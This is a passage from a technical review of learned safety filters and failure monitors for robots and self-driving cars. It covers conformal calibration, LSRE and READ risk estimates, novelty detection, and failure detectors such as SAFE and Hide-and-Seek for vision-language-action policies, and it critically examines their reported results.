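At the same level of missed hazards, the separate encoder's filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals that the block didn't cut off. But 37% of all its episodes, including those with an unreachable goal, ended with the ball against a wall, and 11% ended with it against the block. With the separate encoder's filter, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended against a wall, partly because these filters often stopped the ball before it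 had gone far.

The filter on the planner's latent state could meet its overall bound and still miss 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because most hazards may come from walls, and the ball's position and speed help to predict those. If one hazard in ten came from the block, missing 15% of them would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. To bound the miss rate for one kind of hazard, an engineer has to calibrate on that kind separately.

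A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action, but with the block in different places, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner's latent states were almost identical within each pair, and its filter never distinguished the two scenes. The jointly trained filter got both decisions right in 10% of pairs, and the separate encoder's filter in 86%.

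The maze world model was trained with the action reconstruction of Toso and colleagues, but it still lost the block. This may be because pushes move the ball and not the block, although the test doesn't isolate the cause. More surprisingly, adding the labels to the training loss helped little, even though the safety readout worked so well for the cart-pole encoders. Those encoders started from four physical quantities instead of images, and their readout had ten times the weight of the other terms, while the maze labels had a weight of one. Mootz and colleagues trained the joint model only once, so a different weight might give a better result.

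The refusal rates also depend on how good each classifier is. A filter that received the true positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. Since this filter had all the relevant information, the extra refusals must come from its classifier. The separate encoder's advantage disappeared when Mootz and colleagues allowed a 20% miss rate.

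All these results come from one maze and one world model. The conformal bound also may not hold for a planner that heads for a goal, because the calibration hazards came from random actions. Such a planner proposes different actions, and its hazards may not resemble those used for calibration. Mootz and colleagues plan to extend the bound to a planner's actions.

### Planning with calibrated errors

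*Pixels to Proofs* presents SLS², a planner that aims for a probabilistic guarantee over a whole sequence of actions. In its constrained tasks, it uses a small latent state of 10 to 24 numbers. It accounts for prediction errors while choosing a plan, instead of checking another controller's actions afterwards.

SLS² measures the world model's prediction errors on recorded transitions and uses conformal calibration to find an ellipsoid that should contain the next error. If a plan has T steps and an accepted failure probability of δ, each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/T. With T = 10 and δ = 0.1, the ellipsoid must contain each step's error with 99% probability. The chance that at least one of the ten errors falls outside is then at most 10%.

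The planner next works out how errors of that size would spread through the plan, given that the controller corrects some of them. This gives a tube, which consists of a region for each future step that should contain the real latent state. A classifier identifies latent states that break the constraint, with a threshold calibrated on images of violations. The planner uses linear approximations to check each tube against the classifier, and accepts a plan only if its entire tube passes.

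In two simulated tasks, the tubes made a large difference. When two robot arms had to carry a rope over a bump, SLS² avoided contact in all 35 trials, while the same planner without tubes avoided it in 69%. When a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres, the success rates were 94% with tubes and 31% without. In a third task, which limited a joint angle, the planner never broke the constraint, even without tubes. The only test on real robots did not include a safety constraint.

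Under the theorem, the real latent states stay in the tube with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, the ellipsoids used for the plan cover the ellipsoids at the states the robot actually visits, and the controller keeps the latent state in the tube for every error inside those ellipsoids. The last assumption isn't guaranteed, because SLS² calculates the tube from a linear approximation of a nonlinear model.

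Exchangeability is doubtful here for two reasons. First, according to the paper's appendix, the calibration transitions come from the same expert runs as the training data, and a model often makes smaller errors on data it has trained on than on new data. Second, the planner chooses its actions to satisfy a constraint, which can make them differ from the recorded ones. In the gripper task, the training data made the arm tend to lift the cube too high, so it had to move differently from the recordings to obey the limit. The guarantee for the rope was weak even if the assumptions hold. Its calibration used an error level of 0.4, and if that level covers a whole plan, the tube could fail in up to 40% of plans. The results were much better than this, but they don't show whether the assumptions hold in new conditions.

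The theorem is also about latent states, so the problem of fibers remains. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a rope that clears the bump and a rope that touches it, the tube can be correct while the real rope makes contact. Calibrating the classifier on violations partly addresses this, because violations that the encoder makes look safe raise the threshold, and the planner then has to reject more plans. As in the maze, though, that bound applies only to violations like those in the calibration images. A planner that searches for the best plan the classifier will accept may end up at the latent states where the classifier is wrong.

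## Risk scores and risk maps in self-driving cars

How dangerous a road scene is often depends on what things mean as well as where they are. A car may pass a school bus parked for the night, but it must wait if the bus has its stop sign out, even if every distance and speed is the same.

Researchers working on self-driving cars have mostly used embeddings to recognise such dangers with simpler methods than the reachability filters for robot arms. One system computes a risk score that serves as a warning. Another turns the embedding into a risk map that influences the planned path.

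### Turning rules in words into a fast classifier

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can recognise many such situations, but they are slow. *LSRE* (latent semantic rule encoding; Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one to label recorded scenes in advance and trains a small classifier to reproduce those labels during driving.

All the scenes come from the CARLA driving simulator and cover three rules: yield to an emergency vehicle coming from behind, follow the temporary lanes of a construction zone, and stop for a school bus. Each rule has a familiar setting with 100 clips, each ten seconds long at ten frames per second. Each rule also has a rare setting, which differs in layout and appearance and has only ten clips for training and another 100 for testing.

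The vision-language model labels every tenth frame, and the next nine frames get the same label. For each query, the model receives four images from around the car, the car's own state, the distance moved since the last query, its previous answer and a fixed prompt. Reusing labels avoids nine queries out of ten, but if a bus puts out its stop sign just after a queried frame, almost a second of violation is labelled safe in the training data.

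A recurrent world model encodes each frame as a latent state z. The classifier learns a margin g(z) that is negative during a violation, using the same kind of hinge loss as the candy-bag classifier. After training, the car no longer needs the vision-language model. LSRE takes 9.4 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-5-mini, a large model that Cheng and colleagues queried over the internet. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in the time LSRE takes and 44 metres in the time GPT-5-mini takes.

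### How well the small classifier copies the large model

In the familiar settings, LSRE classified 89.5% of frames correctly on average, and GPT-5-mini 94.1%. In the rare settings, the figures were 81.3% and 84.8%. The two methods also differed in the kind of error they made. The table shows the share of violation frames that each method caught and the share of safe frames that it wrongly flagged. The second share was calculated from the published accuracy and recall and the proportion of safe frames in each setting.

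| Rule and setting | LSRE: caught | LSRE: wrongly flagged | GPT-5-mini: caught | GPT-5-mini: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, familiar | 99% | 25% | 84% | 2% |
| Construction zone, familiar | 92% | 15% | 90% | under 1% |
| School bus, familiar | 93% | 6% | 97% | 2% |
| Emergency vehicle, rare | 92% | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| Construction zone, rare | 77% | 33% | 74% | 14% |
| School bus, rare | 93% | 29% | 96% | 28% |

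The results on familiar clips may be too favourable. The evaluation covers 60,000 frames, the total for 100 clips in each of the six settings, so it seems to include familiar clips also used for training.

In the rare school-bus setting, both methods flagged more than a quarter of the safe frames. LSRE may have learned this error from its labels. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tested how well vision-language models recognise driving conditions in camera images and found a recall of 0.73. It calls this recall too low for use on board but good enough for offline work, where people can correct mistakes. LSRE uses its large model offline, but its on-board classifier learns any mistakes that nobody corrects.

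The rare settings each had ten training clips and involved the same three rules. They show that LSRE can adapt with little data to scenes that look different, but they don't test a new rule. GPT-5-mini could apply a new rule if its prompt were changed, whereas LSRE would need new labels and more training.

Cheng and colleagues measured false alarms separately on 30 minutes of routine simulated driving. The classifier alone flagged 8.3% of frames. They then added hysteresis, which starts an alarm when the margin falls below one threshold and ends it when the margin rises above a higher one. With thresholds of −0.2 and 0.2, for example, a margin that wavers between −0.1 and 0.1 neither starts nor ends an alarm. This reduced the flagged frames to 1.0%, or about 18 seconds in total. A harder test would include school buses without their stop signs out, to check whether the classifier has learned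 the rule or just reacts to buses.

### Warnings from a sum of future margins

To warn before a violation begins, LSRE's world model predicts the next 50 latent states, or five seconds of driving. LSRE then adds up their margins:

V_latent(zₜ) = g(zₜ) + γ g(zₜ₊₁) + γ² g(zₜ₊₂) + … + γ⁵⁰ g(zₜ₊₅₀)

It gives a warning when the sum falls below zero. Safe moments can cancel out dangerous ones in this sum, although Cheng and colleagues call the estimate conservative. Suppose that γ is 1, the predictions are perfect, and every margin is either 1 or −1. If a lasting violation is three seconds away, the sum contains 30 safe frames and 21 unsafe ones, so it equals 9 and there is no warning. The sum turns negative only when the violation is 2.5 seconds away. A violation that lasts two seconds would never trigger a warning. The safety value function of the earlier filters keeps the lowest margin instead,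 so a single unsafe frame is enough to trigger one.

Across the three rules, LSRE detected between 99.5% and 100% of violations. Its first alarm came on average 1.5 seconds before the start of the violation for emergency vehicles, 2.8 seconds for school buses and 3.3 seconds for construction zones. GPT-5-mini's average lead time was below half a second for each rule, partly because it checked only whether the current frame broke a rule. Its delay of 2.9 seconds would also have made its warnings arrive after the violation had started.

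The lead times are hard to interpret because a false alarm also counts as an early warning. In the construction clips, only about 3.8 of the ten seconds are safe, averaged over both settings. An average lead of 3.3 seconds means the first alarm usually came within about half a second of the start of the clip. An alarm that was always on would have scored even better. The emergency-vehicle result is more convincing, since those clips contain about six seconds of safe driving and the alarm came 1.5 seconds ahead.

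### A map of risk over space and time

LSRE gives one number for the whole scene, which doesn't show where the danger is. *READ* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) trains a network to produce a risk map as part of an end-to-end planner, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. The map shows the road from above, covering 80 metres ahead and 32 metres to each side. Its eight layers show the risk at half-second intervals, up to four seconds into the future.

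Each layer is a sum of smooth bumps, one for every square metre:

R(x, y, t) = Σ wᵢₜ Gᵢₜ(x, y)

Gᵢₜ(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/(2σₓ²) − (y − yᵢ)²/(2σᵧ²))

Here G is a Gaussian, a two-dimensional bell curve. Its centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) stays fixed, and for each scene and moment the network predicts its weight w, between 0 and 1, and its widths σₓ and σᵧ. With a weight of 1 and both widths at half a metre, a Gaussian contributes 0.64 at its centre and almost nothing three metres away. With both widths at two metres, it contributes 0.04 at its centre and 0.013 three metres away. The network can therefore produce a sharp edge at a kerb and a gradual one around a moving car. Because wide Gaussians are low, a wide area of high risk needs many neighbouring ones.

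Nobody can supply the correct risk for every point on such a map, so Liu and colleagues combine five training terms, most of which apply only in certain places. The last column gives the planner's benchmark score without that row's term. With all five terms, the planner scored 90.02.

| Training term | Where it applies | Target for the risk | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Areas where cars can't drive | A fixed high value | 89.57 |
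| Other road users | The places they occupy at each future moment | The same high value | 89.71 |
| Demonstrated path | Points on the human driver's path | Zero | 89.62 |
| Driver's reaction | Where the car would be at constant velocity | Higher if the driver departed further from it | 89.73 |
| Sparsity | Every cell | As low as possible | 89.80 |

The driver's reaction provides information that the other labels don't. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and the driver brakes, so it covers 12 metres in the next two seconds instead of 20. The training program divides this 8-metre gap by the 90th-percentile gap in the training data. If that is 10 metres, the target risk at the 20-metre point is 0.8. The term has less weight when the driver turns, because people also turn to follow their route.

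READ could help with hazards that depend on the meaning of a scene. The lane beside a stopped school bus is drivable and may be empty, so neither the map nor the positions of other road users would mark it as risky. But if the recorded drivers stopped there, their braking would raise the estimated risk further along the lane. READ could then learn to avoid the lane without a written rule, if the training data contain enough such stops.

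The sparsity term adds the risk map's average value to the training loss. Without it, the network could assign high risk almost everywhere except on the demonstrated path and still satisfy the terms for kerbs and cars. But the sparsity term also lowers risk wherever no other term raises it, so Liu and colleagues warn that low risk outside the annotated regions doesn't mean safety. An open manhole missing from both the road map and the annotations would tend to get a low value. The UNISafe filter, by contrast, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures.

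### How the map affects the path

In the end-to-end planners, the map influences the path only through training. The training loss is the error in the path plus a multiple of the error in the map, and the network computes both outputs from the same internal features. The features therefore have to represent nearby risks, which may help the part of the network that plans the path. During driving, that part doesn't use the map, so a high mapped risk along the chosen path can't stop the car from following it.

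Liu and colleagues also built READ into a vision-language-action model. The part of this model that chooses the path receives the internal vectors that the network uses to produce the map, so risk information can affect the path while the car drives.

Adding READ raised two planners' scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in which other road users don't react to the planned path. The score, out of 100, multiplies two ratings, for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on the drivable area, by an average of progress, time to collision and comfort. TransFuser, an older planner, improved from 84.0 to 84.6, and Drive-JEPA, a newer one, improved from 89.1 to 90.0. Drive-JEPA's rating for avoiding collisions rose from 98.7 to 99.0. The vision-language-action version scored 90.7, and the best similar model it was compared with scored 90.3.

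A more controlled experiment kept the planner the same and changed only the map it was trained to produce. The planner scored 89.06 with ordinary labels such as "road" and "vehicle", 89.49 with a risk map calculated from fixed rules, and 90.02 with READ's learned risk map. About half of READ's gain over ordinary labels therefore came from having a risk map at all. Combining the ordinary labels with READ's map gave a score of only 89.23.

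Some of these differences may be noise. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the sparsity term and got scores of 89.80, 89.29, 90.02 and 89.66. It is hard to see why a small weight should do worse than none and a moderate weight better than either. If training runs vary by half a point, we can't tell from the table of removed terms which terms matter. READ's overall benefit is more credible because it appeared with both planners and again on a newer version of the benchmark, where the score rose from 89.4 to 90.1.

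The map can also correct a finished path. If the average risk along the path is above a threshold, an optimiser shifts its points toward lower risk while keeping the motion smooth. This raised the scores of two planners, from 84.14 to 84.75 for TransFuser and from 88.08 to 88.43 for DiffusionDrive. The average has the same weakness as LSRE's sum. If one of eight points has a risk of 0.8 and the others have none, the average is 0.1, and the path may pass unchanged. Liu and colleagues don't present the map as a calibrated probability of collision, so engineers can't choose the threshold by deciding how many crashes are acceptable.

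### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Neither LSRE's score nor READ's map shows when a scene is unlike the training data. Richter and Roy's early method, in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), detects such scenes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct images unlike its training data poorly, so a poor reconstruction marks an image as novel. In familiar kinds of places, a real mobile robot using this method relied on a separate neural network to navigate and drove 50% faster than with a cautious standard controller. In novel places, it switched to the cautious controller and collected data for further training.

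*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of the idea on road images. It trained a density model on general-purpose vision networks' embeddings of normal driving images. An image counts as unfamiliar if its density is below a threshold that 95% of normal images pass. The table shows the share of changed images that wrongly passed as normal for three of the networks.

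| Change | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Unexpected objects on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Roads in India | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grounding DINO detected every image with artificial raindrops but missed a third of those with real rain, where the lens was clear. Testing only with artificial effects would have overstated its performance. The perfect scores for India may also be partly due to a difference in cameras. Because 5% of normal images fail the test, a car that checked ten frames per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, unless it combined several frames.

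DINOv2, the encoder in the candy-bag filter, was the worst of the three at detecting changes. This insensitivity may have helped the filter work with new bags and backgrounds. An encoder whose output changes little with the weather is useful for control but poor for detecting bad weather. The earlier layers of such an encoder may retain more information about the weather. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used features from one of these layers and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on images from the same bad-weather collection. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen bad-weather image scores higher than a randomly chosen image without bad weather, so guessing gives 0.5.

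### Unfamiliar scenes and failed plans

How familiar a scene is does not determine how dangerous it is. Keser and colleagues tested whether their score also predicts errors by a network that labels every pixel of a road image. They trained the network on the Cityscapes street images and tested it on images from India. Its accuracy score rose from 43.6 to 49.4 when they kept only the quarter of the images most similar to the training data. The score helped to find easier images, but this improvement required rejecting three quarters of the test images.

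The link was much weaker for planned paths. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) studied an end-to-end planner called VAD on recorded drives. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. Almost a third of the 5,119 test frames were failures. The table shows how well different inputs predicted these failures.

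| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the front-camera embedding | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view embedding | 0.526 |
| Classifier on the planner's embedding | 0.844 |
| Classifier on the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path | 0.900 |
| Classifier on all of these, including the planner's embedding | 0.890 |

Novelty was almost useless for predicting failure, whereas a classifier trained on examples of failure worked well. But the best results didn't need an embedding. The planned path helps to define failure in this test, so a classifier given that path has an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore also predicted when the car would pass within a metre of another road user, which depends on positions that the classifier wasn't given. The planner's embedding scored 0.705 and the simpler inputs 0.703. In this experiment the embedding could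 predict failure, but reading it directly added nothing measurable to information already available outside the network.

Novelty worked better in the other test, on a network that draws lane maps. It predicted large errors with an AUROC of up to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a classifier trained on embeddings and 0.83 for one trained only on the finished map.

Prediction error is another possible sign of novelty. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranked 1,322 driving scenes by how badly a model predicted their embeddings, to test whether complex scenes would come first. The ranking's average precision was 0.512, compared with 0.489 for an encoder with random weights and 0.436 for chance. The random encoder's top 5% of scenes included a higher share of complex scenes than the trained model's top 5%.

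Embeddings can still be useful for comparing large sets of drives. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applied them to data from real road tests and found differences between test periods, such as more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road that made the car slow down. It then adjusted a performance measure from the first period to the conditions of two later ones, leaving errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. This helps engineers tell whether the car improved or the route was just easier, but the comparison is made after the drives, so it can't provide warnings during one.

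Engineers can also use an embedding of crashes to create dangerous situations for testing. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the positions and motion of two colliding vehicles with seven numbers, which an encoder compresses to five. Crashes of the same type form clusters in this latent space, and the method steers simulated traffic toward a chosen cluster. On a one-way road, it raised the share of runs that ended in a left sideswipe from 1.2% to 14.7%, but the share with a frontal collision fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. Despite the title, the experiments used artificial crashes, which Lu and colleagues made by combining recorded vehicle tracks from different times and by running a traffic simulator.

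### A warning, a map and a way out

A car that approaches a stopped school bus at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. With the equal margins of the earlier example, LSRE's warning would begin 25 metres before the point where the car has to stop, if the world model predicts that the car will drive on. A perfect safety value function would stay positive until 10 metres before that point, which is the last place where the car can start braking and still stop in time. The warning therefore gives a driver or another system 15 metres in which to respond before the car has to brake.

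The difference matters again at 8 metres, where the car can no longer stop in time. The safety value is now negative, but LSRE's alarm is on just as it was at 20 metres and doesn't indicate this change. READ's map might show high risk beyond the stopping point at all these distances, which would make the end-to-end planner more likely to choose a path that ends at that point. If the planner still chose to drive on, nothing in READ would raise an alarm or brake.

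Cheng and colleagues leave to future work how the car should respond to a warning. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues connected a learned collision score to the brakes of a simulated car. Collisions fell from 63.9% to 23.7% of runs when the score used both the planner's embeddings and its predicted paths, and to 26.5% with the embeddings alone. All the runs were dangerous situations, so the reduction doesn't show how often the car would brake needlessly on an ordinary trip.

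None of these experiments let an embedding-based score or map control a car on a public road. The simulated and recorded tests also leave out part of what a value function would need. LSRE already has a world model and a failure classifier, as the candy-bag filter did, so engineers could in principle train a fallback policy for rules such as stopping for a school bus. But that policy would have to practise hard braking and swerving inside the world model, which would have to predict how the drivers behind and beside the car respond. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of these manoeuvres or of other drivers' responses to them.

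## Reading coming failure from a robot policy's internal activations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and it computes large embeddings of the scene each time. A monitor can read these embeddings, often called internal activations, with almost no extra computation. It uses the outcomes of earlier runs to estimate whether the current run is heading for failure. It needs no world model because it doesn't predict future states.

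VLAs fail often enough to make such a warning useful. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) put typical success rates at 80% to 90% on tasks from the training data and 30% to 60% on new ones. They designed a single monitor, also called SAFE, for all tasks, because an operator who uses one VLA for many tasks can't collect failures of every new task in advance.

### Where failed runs gather

Gu and colleagues ran a VLA called π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, and recorded its embeddings. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together and doesn't use information about which runs failed. Embeddings from failed runs of different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the failure zone. In one run, the embeddings stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

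Failures of another VLA, OpenVLA, instead formed many small clusters, because its arm tended to freeze or shake in different positions. On a real robot arm, the map showed no clear separation between failures and successes, and Gu and colleagues suspect that failures of these more varied tasks had too little in common. The single zone for π0-FAST may also reflect one typical breakdown, in which the arm became unstable and moved out of the camera's view, which looks much the same in every task. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also found little separation by outcome in a two-dimensional projection of OpenVLA's embeddings. But such maps leave out most of the dimensions, so a trained detector may find a difference that isn't visible in them.

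### Two small detectors

SAFE reads the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts its internal vectors into actions. This layer produces many vectors at each step, one for each output token in OpenVLA and π0-FAST. π0 turns random noise into a sequence of actions over several rounds, and has one vector for each planned action in each round. SAFE takes the first vector, the last, both, or the average, whichever worked best on held-out runs of the training tasks.

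One detector is a feed-forward network with two layers. It reads a single embedding and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

s_t = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t

The other is a recurrent network (an LSTM), which retains information from earlier embeddings and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Unlike the running total, this score can fall as well as rise. If a robot fumbles a grasp, so that p is 0.9 for five steps, and then recovers, the running total still includes the 4.5 added during the fumble.

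Both detectors learn from successful and failed runs, with one label per run. For the feed-forward network, the training loss adds t − s_t at every step of a failed run and s_t at every step of a successful one. This pushes p toward 1 throughout a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong. Earlier steps also count for more because each step's p is included in every later total, so in a failed run of 100 steps, the first step has 100 times the weight of the last. The recurrent network also gets the run's label at every step. Either detector trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

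### A threshold that changes over time

Failure scores vary during a normal run. A score kept as a running total grows as the run continues, and a difficult grasp may produce higher scores than moving through free space. SAFE therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and gives the full calculation.

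Engineers split the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μ_t at each step and a spread σ_t, which is the largest deviation from the mean at that step once the most extreme runs are set aside. Each run in the second group then gets a single number,

D = max over t of (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t

For an accepted false-alarm rate of, say, 15%, the usual conformal rule picks a value h from these numbers, and the threshold at step t is μ_t + hσ_t. If h is 1.5, the threshold is 0.16 at a quiet moment with a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.04, and 0.6 during a grasp with a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2.

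A new successful run sets off an alarm only if its D is at least h. The probability of this is about 15% if the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and it covers the whole run because D is a maximum over all steps. Liu and colleagues also tried calibrating each moment separately in a detector for OpenVLA runs. Alarms came earlier, after 15% of the run on average instead of 45%, but balanced accuracy on failed and successful runs fell from 0.74 to 0.62. In Park and colleagues' tests with π0 on new tasks, a threshold that varied over time gave a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.70 for a single calibrated threshold. For OpenVLA, the two kinds of threshold did equally well.

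Exchangeability is doubtful on a new task, because the calibration runs come from old tasks. When Gu and colleagues tested this, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

Gu and colleagues held out three of the ten LIBERO tasks, one of four tasks on each of two robots in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and three of 13 tasks on a real arm, such as closing a door or unfolding a cloth. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones, first on familiar tasks and then on new ones. The nearest-neighbour method checks whether an embedding is closer to stored embeddings from failures or from successes, without a trained detector.

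| Policy and setting | SAFE, feed-forward | SAFE, recurrent | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.60 |

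The embeddings contain information about failure, since even the untrained method did well in simulation. Training a detector helped most on new SimplerEnv tasks and made little difference for π0-FAST in LIBERO. Methods based on the probabilities of OpenVLA's and π0-FAST's output tokens were weaker, with average scores between 0.54 and 0.62 on new simulated tasks. On the real arm, no method did much better than guessing when the task was new.

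LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore look perfect. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues evaluated all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

SAFE often raised its alarm before a human annotator would have stepped in. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, the feed-forward detector flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step.

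### New tasks and novelty scores

Some monitors learn only from successful runs and treat departures from them as signs of failure. FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compared several such scores for policies trained on one task. According to Gu and colleagues, two novelty scores did best, random network distillation and logpZO. Random network distillation trains a network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures novelty. logpZO models the distribution of the successful data with a network. FIPER, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), combines a novelty score for observations with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its actions.

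In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on the VLA π0.5 in six simulated tasks. They trained each monitor once on all six tasks, then repeatedly on three, holding out the other three as new tasks.

| Score | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, novelty of the VLA's activations | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, novelty of the images | 0.87 | 0.66 |
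| FIPER, uncertainty about actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The novelty scores lost most of their value because a new instruction or object makes the whole run unfamiliar, whether or not the robot succeeds. Uncertainty about actions didn't have this problem, probably because it can stay low even in an unfamiliar scene. A failing run can also look familiar. For example, a gripper that closes just beside a cup may look like one in a successful grasp until the arm lifts and the cup stays on the table. SAFE held up best in this comparison, but it was trained on failed runs as well as successful ones.

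### Finding when a failure starts

A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and fail only when placing it. SAFE gives each run a single label, so its training treats the grasp as a failure too. Hide-and-Seek, by Park and colleagues, also uses one label per run but changes the training objective.

Their first loss compares only the highest scores of a failed run and a successful one:

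max{0, m − (highest score in the failed run) + (highest score in the successful run)}

Here m is a margin. Suppose a failed run has scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and a successful run peaks at 0.3. With m = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. Training raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.3, but doesn't require the early steps of the failed run to score high.

The second loss treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by a set margin. In the example, the sharpest rise is at the third step, and the average is 0.15 before it and 0.65 from it onward, so a margin of 0.2 is already met. This loss depends on the detector's estimate of when the failure began, so training starts with the first loss alone. A detector trained with only the second loss reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.6. Training with only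 the first loss gave 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.86 for π0, and adding the second raised these to 0.84 and 0.89.

The next table compares balanced accuracy on new tasks. VLABench is a simulated benchmark, and the last two rows report results from a real robot arm, with one new task at a time.

| Policy and setting | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, feed-forward | Best method other than SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
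| π0, LIBERO | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Hide-and-Seek consistently outperforms SAFE, but on VLABench a nearest-neighbour method did almost as well. Each result for a new task on a real robot arm comes from only 40 runs. The clearest improvement is in timing. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each LIBERO failure on video. Among the failures it detected, Hide-and-Seek raised the alarm before that point, by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. For OpenVLA on new tasks, SAFE's feed-forward detector was late by 27% of the run's length.

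*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead uses step-by-step labels from people, but for as few runs as possible. Its detector first learns from rough labels that a program computes from the policy's planned actions. For example, π0 plans 50 actions, carries out five and then plans again. The rough failure label rises if the new plan differs from the old one where they overlap, or if the planned movements are large. The program then picks the training runs on which the detector is least certain, 15% of the runs of the familiar tasks, and a person marks when each went wrong.

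On seven new LIBERO tasks, Ma and colleagues measured how well the detectors separated failing steps from normal ones. FailureSpot reached an AUROC of 0.91 for π0 and 0.86 for π0-FAST, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for the better of the two SAFE detectors. For OpenVLA it had no advantage (0.67 against 0.68), and it was slightly worse than SAFE at telling whole failed runs from successful ones (0.56 against 0.57). Ma and colleagues suggest that the whole-run result may be weaker because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. The rough labels may also suit OpenVLA badly because it often fails by freezing, and if the terms in the label all have positive weights, an arm that barely moves gets a low failure label.

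The rough labels can't replace the human ones. A feed-forward detector trained on them alone scored 0.31 for π0 on new tasks, so it tended to rank normal steps as more likely to be failing than failed ones. But the rough labels were a better starting point than whole-run labels. With the same human labeling afterwards, a detector first trained on rough labels reached 0.91, compared with 0.80 for one first trained on whole-run labels.

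### Monitoring progress without failure labels

Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot both need failed runs, which take time to collect and can damage equipment. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this need by training a monitor to estimate how much of the task remains. In a successful run of T steps, the remaining share at step t is 1 − t/T, so a program can label every step using only t and T. They then fit a linear function, called a probe, that predicts this share from the VLA's activations. The failure score is the difference between the probe's estimate and the share that would remain at the same step in a successful run of average length.

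Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 0.4 of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.7, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set on held-out successful runs.

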